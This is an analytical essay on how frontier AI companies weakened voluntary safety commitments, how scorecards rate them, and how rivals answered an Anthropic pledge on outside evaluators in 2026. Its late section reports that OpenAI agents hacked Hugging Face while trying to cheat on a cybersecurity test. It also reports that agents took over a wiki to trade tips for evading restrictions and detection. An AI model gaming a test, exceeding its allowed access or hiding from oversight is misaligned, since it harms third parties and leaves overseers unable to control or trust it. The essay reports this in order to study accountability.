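### How the promises loosened

A company that revises its framework isn't necessarily retreating from its promises. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended publishing vague commitments early and improving them with experience, as technology companies do with products, because rigorous methods might take decades to develop. He suggested that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the open questions.

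Some of Anthropic's changes fit this description. In October 2024 it began to allow six months instead of three between certain rounds of tests, because the shorter interval had forced staff to run frequent tests rather than better ones. Other changes are harder to see as learning. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to define level 4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training a level 3 model. On 14 May it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its reason was that too few employees could do this to add much to the risk. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards.

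Obsolete reported the missing definition at the time. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had a defined process for changing it, including board approval. That describes the process fairly, but Anthropic designed it, and nobody outside the company could have blocked the change. How often a company revises its framework is therefore not very informative by itself. A better test is whether a revision requires the company to do more or less before its next release.

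Companies also began to make their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. Anthropic's 2023 exception was for an emergency on the scale of a rogue state. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any other developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards while arguing to the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind adopted a comparable provision in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

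OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the conditions. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, but only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It must also share information showing that they are more protective.

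Suppose OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse rate 8 out of 10, and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could go down to 4 if it judged that this added little to the overall risk. The worse the rival's safeguards are, the easier that judgement becomes, because a terrorist who can already use the rival's model gains little from OpenAI's. Requiring OpenAI to stay ahead of the rival prevents the companies from undercutting each other until no safeguards are left, but it also means that the lowest standard OpenAI may adopt depends on the least careful company at the frontier.

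Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already released. That passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce when a rival's conduct changed the decision. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model, though it may summarise or redact them.

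Fortune (2025) reported that the clause quickly drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark. Critics also objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework, so it no longer had to test whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI answered that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

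Like safety frameworks, the norm against military use has loosened. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 all four gradually changed course and sought defence work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Each reversal made the next less noticeable. But the companies also had the same potential customer, the US military, and might have changed course without each other's example.

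### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. It argued that a company that paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

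Anthropic gave three more specific reasons. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

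Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Its third was that the higher levels might require measures no company could take alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

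The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. The researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring it could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause. Any promise has this weakness when the company that would bear the burden also judges whether the conditions apply.

These arguments show that the old promise was difficult to keep, but not that Anthropic had reached the point of having to choose whether to keep it. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concedes that the situation it warns about, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before facing that situation, so it never found out how a pause by a leading company would have affected rivals or politicians.

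The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its existing level 3 protections. The stronger measures, such as security against theft by most states, are recommendations that it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
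- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their standard and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything.

The second promise is close to the conditional commitment that AI Lab Watch described, so a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Both this promise and OpenAI's clause also require a company to know how well its rivals' safeguards work. OpenAI has to confirm "rigorously" that a rival's safeguards are worse, and Anthropic needs "strong evidence" that its rivals' safeguards are good. Neither company can inspect the other's safeguards directly, so unless outside evaluators can examine several companies and report what they find, each will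 have to judge its rivals from what those rivals publish, while having a stake in the conclusion.

In exchange, Anthropic offered more openness. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them. Anthropic must have outsiders review a Risk Report only when the report covers a model able to automate AI research and Anthropic has removed information that matters to judging the risk. Since April 2026, the trust that elects much of Anthropic's board has been able to request a review in other cases.

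Anthropic had once promised to stop under certain conditions, but now it mainly promised to tell people how dangerous it thought its models were. That makes outside checks more important, because outsiders can see that a company that pauses has released nothing, but they can't see whether a Risk Report is complete. Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework".

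They support the revision on balance, though their first reaction was negative. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a promise it would not keep. They also think the Risk Reports go beyond what other companies publish. Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own, without becoming more open in return. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was describing a wider retreat, although that does not show that Anthropic's revision caused it.

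### The critics' answer

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but "races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of building AI faster.

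Hendrycks argued that a company can't credibly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn in public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction, but in private drive the race and boast to prospective investors that such AI is their competitive advantage. Anthropic has also made this boast fairly openly, in a share filing that describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

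Anthropic's main excuse is that it can't stop because its rivals won't. But Anthropic is also at the frontier, so OpenAI and Google can point to it when they say the same. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing much harder for regulation that binds them all. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

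The statement has weaknesses. Its signers say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, but Anthropic announced the February revision in a long public post that explained what had failed. "Quietly" better describes the changes of spring 2025. The signers also judge Anthropic's conduct rather than test its models, and they leave open whether Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, signed the statement, although xAI had published its first model card for Grok 4 six weeks late.

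Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint. Investors had known about the February revision for nine months by then, and it does not seem to have deterred them much.

### Influence or coincidence?

The order in which the companies published their frameworks is weak evidence that one influenced the next. OpenAI's first framework came three months after Anthropic's, but both companies were responding to the same British summit, and Google DeepMind published its own just before the Seoul summit. Anthropic now says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, which is accurate for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months.

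Wording is also weak evidence that one company copied another, because the companies avoided each other's vocabulary. Anthropic used safety levels, OpenAI used scores, and Google used "critical capability levels". Their policies are similar enough in structure to suggest a common source, but that source could have been METR rather than one of the companies.

Explicit citations are stronger evidence of influence. OpenAI mentioned responsible scaling policies in its first framework. The first footnote of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cited the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the September 2025 version still cited all four, along with the Frontier Model Forum. These references show that the companies read each other's documents, but the credit is spread across several organizations. OpenAI later credited METR with introducing the idea when it explained the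 origins of its legal compliance framework. Anthropic's contribution was probably to show that a frontier company would commit to such a policy and could keep building models under it.

Citations are less useful for tracing how promises loosen, because a company has fewer reasons to admit copying a rival's weaker promise than to advertise matching a stronger one. OpenAI's 2025 clause closely resembles the exception that Anthropic had widened six months earlier, but does not mention Anthropic.

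Amodei describes how a company's practices can spread through recruiting, which would leave no trace in any document. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates may name the practice to please their new employer, which would give the other companies a false impression of how much recruits care. Amodei is also describing his own strategy, and he gives no examples of a company that changed.

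The best evidence that the companies influence one another is in their current rules. OpenAI has specified when a rival's weaker safeguards would let it lower its own, and Anthropic when a rival's better safeguards would oblige it to improve.

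## Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary promises, but outsiders can't tell how many. Researchers have scored the companies on their 2023 promises to the White House, their safety frameworks and how much they disclose. Nearly all of this work relies on what the companies publish, so a low score can mean either that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did.

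### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three co-authors examined all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses into two indicators: whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bug bounty covered its AI systems.

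A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

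| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The 92% average is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got those points automatically. The other half still averaged 84%. The paper's summary gives 17% for model weights instead of 23%. The difference is due to Palantir, which gets zero in the text but full marks in the detailed scores.

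The 34% is the average for what the researchers call third-party reporting, which covers only bounties and similar rewards. That is much narrower than letting evaluators into a company. Eight companies scored zero. Unlike a security measure, a bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a zero probably means the company had none for its AI systems.

Companies did little better on other kinds of outside scrutiny. Eight of the 16 showed that they had brought in outsiders to red-team their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five reported safety evaluations.

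The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation harder to detect. Companies could be even more generous when scoring themselves. Meta said that publishing material about its models met its promise to share information, but Wang's team counted this only as public reporting.

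### Did signing change anything?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the ten other companies averaged 41%. These differences alone do not show that signing early or joining the Forum made companies behave better.

But these two patterns overlap almost entirely, because six of the seven early signatories are the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, signed in July 2023 but never joined the Forum, and it scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that signing early was enough for a high score.

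The six Forum members were also likely to score well whatever they signed. They are among the largest and richest AI developers, with staff to test models and write reports. The White House aimed its commitments at companies like them. A promise to protect model weights, for example, makes little sense for a signatory that mostly doesn't develop models. Wang's team suspects the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

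The study can't show that signing caused the companies' conduct, because it scored only signatories, and scored each of them once, about a year and a half after the first promises. To show that, researchers would also need to know what the companies were doing before July 2023 and what similar companies did without signing.

### How firm are the safety frameworks?

A safety framework ought to be easier to check than the White House commitments, because it sets out in advance what a company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how much twelve frameworks commit companies to doing. Working at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, the researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and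 reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. This is a harsh standard for a young industry, since airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their rules. So the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion from any of the twelve. It would get 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where copying the best answers would give 75% and the median was 20%.

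Independent oversight was especially weak. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. It was often unclear who would make the final decision.

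Few companies have firmly committed to letting outsiders check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic is the clearest exception. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited its framework with third-party checks on procedure and external reviews of its risk reports. They found no internal or external audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's framework and no audit or oversight body in xAI's, and the institute recommended that Meta create a way to audit its framework. Anthropic's commitment still has limits. Procedural checks can show whether the company followed its policy, but not whether doing so was enough to make a model safe, and the policy requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances.

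Stelling and colleagues checked whether each document contained a commitment, but did not judge the commitment's quality or whether the company acted on it. A careless company with a well-written framework could therefore outscore a careful company with a short one. The wording matters more now that laws refer to these documents. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it's still unclear what counts as a violation. The fines should make companies take their frameworks more seriously, but, like the threat of lawsuits, they also give companies a reason to write vaguely.

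### Do scores rise after publication?

Public scorecards are meant to change behaviour as well as measure it. The Future of Life Institute says its AI Safety Index makes companies' practices comparable in order to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". If this works, scores should rise from one edition to the next.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what risks the models pose and how people use them. Across its three editions, the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

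The rise is good evidence that a scorecard can get companies to disclose more. The researchers used the same 100 indicators in both years, but for the second edition they asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Companies published new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. Some of this was easy to disclose. For example, several companies explained that they did not use human labour to create training data.

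The fall from 58 to 41 doesn't mean that the industry became that much more secretive, because the test and the group of companies scored also changed. The researchers kept only nine indicators the same, added 55 new ones, and made some of the rest stricter. Seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14, and the researchers had to search for information about the other six. They also scored xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, and all three finished below the average.

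Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Changes in scores can also be compared across companies, because every company faced the same new indicators. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, but OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29.

Companies evidently respond to the index while the researchers are preparing it. After seeing their first scores for the 2025 edition, they clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and final scores were about 10 points higher. But most of the biggest developers scored in the middle. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the sample finished fourth to eighth out of 13, while IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have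 little reason to aim for the top. That is roughly what one would expect if customers and journalists punish conspicuous failures but hardly notice the difference between average and good.

Companies still did poorly on outside evaluation. Only five of the 13, including Anthropic and OpenAI, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Google, Meta and xAI were among the eight that did not.

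The Future of Life Institute's index is meant to assess safety as a whole. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts gave letter grades. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

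Scores did not generally rise after the previous edition, in winter 2025. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta got a better grade. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got worse ones, although OpenAI missed another C+ by only 0.02 points. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all improved since the first edition, however. In that edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including an F for Meta, according to a forum post reproducing IEEE Spectrum's coverage, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But the indicators and the panel have also changed, and new laws began to require some of the same practices, so the improvement can't all be due to the index.

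The institute also cannot make companies cooperate. Five companies answered its survey for the winter 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed as a win for transparency. Five also answered in 2026, but for the first time xAI did not.

### Do scorecards reward documents or conduct?

The Transparency Index is designed to reward documentation and does not claim to measure safety. At the end of 2024, for example, Wang's team found no information from 11 of 16 companies about how they protected their model weights. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of the new disclosures. The samples differ, but the two studies share authors and use a similar method, so companies probably are disclosing more about security.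 Nobody outside the companies knows whether the weights are any harder to steal.

Five of the Safety Index's ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company signed, endorsed or reported under a voluntary scheme, and one of those five is a survey run by the institute that publishes the index. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework, but they still got a little credit in that area for signing relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

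Other parts of the index come closer to measuring what companies do. They cover models' performance on safety tests, the harm that products have reportedly done, and how companies treat staff who raise concerns. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. xAI failed the section on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors.

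Weakening a promise seems to do little harm to a company's ranking. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, a B-. The grade is defensible because the document remains the most detailed of the group, but rivals can see that a company can drop its most demanding promise and still rank first.

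The scorecards also overlap, so a company's poor showing in several of them is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assessed frameworks. The institute could not check companies' claims either, so it had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

### A test from the chemical industry

Researchers have tested voluntary promises more directly in the chemical industry. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, many people distrusted the industry. In 1989 its American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on health, safety and the environment. Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations impose them only where citizens and governments think an industry is unsafe, untrustworthy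 or lacking in self-control. Many people now see AI companies this way.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether factories belonging to Responsible Care members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other factories. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the government, and compared each factory's with what they would expect for its size and industry. They found no sign that members' factories improved faster, and they seem to have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because the temptation to take advantage of it can overcome even strong pressure to conform.

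The comparison with non-members matters because members might have cut their emissions without the programme. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that members' factories cut their emissions from 100 units to 80, while similar factories outside the programme went from 100 to 70. The members could truthfully advertise a 20% cut, but the programme could not be credited with it. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox thought the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

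*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems that can undermine a self-regulation programme. The first is adverse selection, where the worst companies join because they have the most to gain from a better image. The second is moral hazard, where companies make less effort once they are members. The third is free riding, where companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work.

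By 2002 the industry had toughened Responsible Care, replacing its original codes and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. He is describing his own influence, but the episode suggests that an unflattering study can lead an industry to accept outside checks. King adds that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones have somebody to discipline members, whether campaigners or a government that threatens to regulate.

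AI companies have some of the same incentives. A disaster at one would damage the reputation of all of them, so each benefits if the industry looks responsible, but each would prefer that the others do the costly work. Like the early Responsible Care program, the White House commitments had no penalties and nobody to monitor compliance.

The comparison fails in two other ways. King and Lenox could measure emissions because the law made members and non-members alike report them, but no equivalent data exist for AI. The harms that frontier companies most fear may be rare or may never have happened, so a careless company could have a clean record for years. Many chemical companies also had not joined Responsible Care, while all the leading American AI developers have signed at least one set of commitments, so researchers have almost no non-signatories to compare them with.

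### What public evidence cannot show

Even a perfect scorecard based on public documents would miss most of what happens inside a company, such as whether staff ran a test competently or whether a model followed the company's rules while only employees were using it. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that outside testing was complete only "after some period of broad internal use", so its staff were widely using a model that outsiders had not finished examining. The public knows this only because OpenAI answered the question, and other companies may do the same or worse.

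The evidence also doesn't show what companies would have done without the promises. A company that already expected to red-team its next model could promise to do so without changing its plans, and later get full marks for keeping its word. Wang's team proposes that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about it and whether it led them to change anything. This would be an improvement, though companies would still be describing their own motives. An evaluator with access to dated internal records could check whether a practice began before or after the promise.

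## What happened when rivals answered Anthropic's September 2026 pledge?

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day. But Altman's promise was a single sentence, and it left out the evaluators' right to publish what they find, without which the public learns little from their access.

### OpenAI's bad summer

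OpenAI had its own reasons to let outsiders in. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They got onto the internet, exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and accessed a limited amount of private data.

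OpenAI did at least acknowledge that incident. In early September Reuters revealed another, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring. OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it, as Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* recounts. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the wiki as a message board to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection. OpenAI said this wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

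The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed did not clearly require it to report the wiki incident. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed the incident, said it was "past time" to define standards for such cases and promised to publish a framework. Amodei's essay came out a week later, so that promise can't have been a reply to it.

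OpenAI's leaders were also calling for restraint in public. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, in a passage that Willison (2026) reprinted on 7 September. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out the company's support for mandatory national safety requirements. The same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman with "serious alarm" about the agents, citing reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of their behaviour. Three days later, Altman promised evaluators employee-like access.

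Anthropic's trouble that week came from its staff. Several current employees publicly supported Jacob Coxon's resignation posts. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one of them, safety lead Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic promised

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is nearly 4,000 words long, according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026). He was worried about AI's growing role in building its successors and about the Hugging Face breach. He warned that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He thought that even a couple of years of slower progress would give researchers time to reduce the danger.

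His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, because competition law might otherwise stop rivals from making such an agreement.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The easiest would ban uses such as making biological weapons. Harder ones would require tests before release or cap the speed at which AI improves itself, and the hardest would pause development altogether.

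Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that teams of evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. They would also have "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", in Amodei's words, quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The word "mostly" allowed exceptions, and when Anthropic admitted METR in October, it kept customer data and model architecture off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

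Amodei wrote that Anthropic's own reports weren't enough because, although they already ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), who grades companies on their documentation, highlighted this in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

The first step is also the easiest for a company to take alone, because evaluators don't slow down its next model. According to Reuters, AI companies promote evaluators for that reason. Amodei's argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" was about agreements between countries, not a company acting alone.

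The later steps may depend on the first. Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that a satellite can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An evaluator inside the building might be able to tell the difference, but would still need an agreed way to measure how fast AI was improving itself, and nobody has one.

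### The replies

Altman answered on X the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called committing to independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same". At the end of the post, he promised to share more soon. The blogger Manton Reece copied out the post that day.

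On Sunday Altman went further, writing that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. A few days later he told a conference in San Francisco that he disliked hearing firms say "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible", according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. He named no company, but the remark fits Anthropic, which wanted the rest of the industry to join before it slowed down. It also fits OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework has allowed it since 2025 to lower some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them.

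Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." This was striking because he had often attacked Anthropic, but it committed SpaceXAI to nothing. Anthropic is also a major customer of Musk's data centres. Within the week he suggested a different idea, that American and Chinese developers should review each other's models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people think this is unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

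Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed working through. He then directed readers to Google's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would develop tests and work with federal agencies. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, which collected the replies, does not quote him promising to admit evaluators, and it quotes nobody from Meta. However, Meta and Google both accepted a general duty to work with an outside auditor or evaluator when they signed the White House accord at the end of the month.

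Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent auditors and wanted mechanisms to make the proposals "more than just talk". He wrote that control of the technology could not rest with "a handful of entities" and needed "broad representation", with room for both closed and open models. He also wanted every firm to be able to build AI on its own knowledge without depending on one provider. Microsoft sells to such firms and so has a commercial interest in this principle, but his objection may still be sound. Nadella announced a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models at the same time.

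Smaller companies objected more harshly. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading companies "a cartel by any other name" for asking to bend competition rules and set terms for everybody else. His criticism of the antitrust waiver is reasonable, since an agreement between the leaders to slow down could well protect their lead. His complaint is much weaker when applied to the evaluators, who need no waiver.

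Hugging Face applied to join Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that safety would not "be solved behind the closed doors of a handful of frontier labs". As the victim of the July breach, the company had an obvious interest in what goes on inside AI companies. But Nvidia had agreed earlier that month to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that Hugging Face would inspect. By mid-October Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face about a role.

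Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had not yet commented on the essay when The Indian Express collected the replies, but he had criticized such warnings at a conference the week before. He said AI companies stressed security because they planned to sell security products, and asked what better way there was "to create demand than to create a problem". A few days later, The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* listed him among those resisting the slowdown, along with David Sacks and President Trump. Huang has a financial interest too, since slower development could mean fewer chip orders.

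Sacks replied that a company can decline to build superintelligence if it doesn't want it. A White House official similarly told Curi that if the companies found the situation so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". The prisoner's dilemma explains why a company might not do this alone, but not why it would put off letting evaluators in, and Anthropic and OpenAI had left themselves no excuse for that kind of delay.

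### What "the same" left out

Altman matched Anthropic's offer in one sentence, though Amodei had taken several paragraphs to describe it. The table below compares the two promises with what each company said later that month, using the wording in ABC News, International Business Times Australia and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The detail about the time to fix problems comes from *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

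| September 2026 | Who | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | Amodei | "Ongoing, employee-like access", with permissions "mostly comparable" to those of internal risk teams | Evaluators publish key findings "without editorial control" |
| 12th | Altman | "Employee-like access" | Nothing |
| Later in the month | Anthropic, on naming its first evaluator | Still working out the details | Still working out the details |
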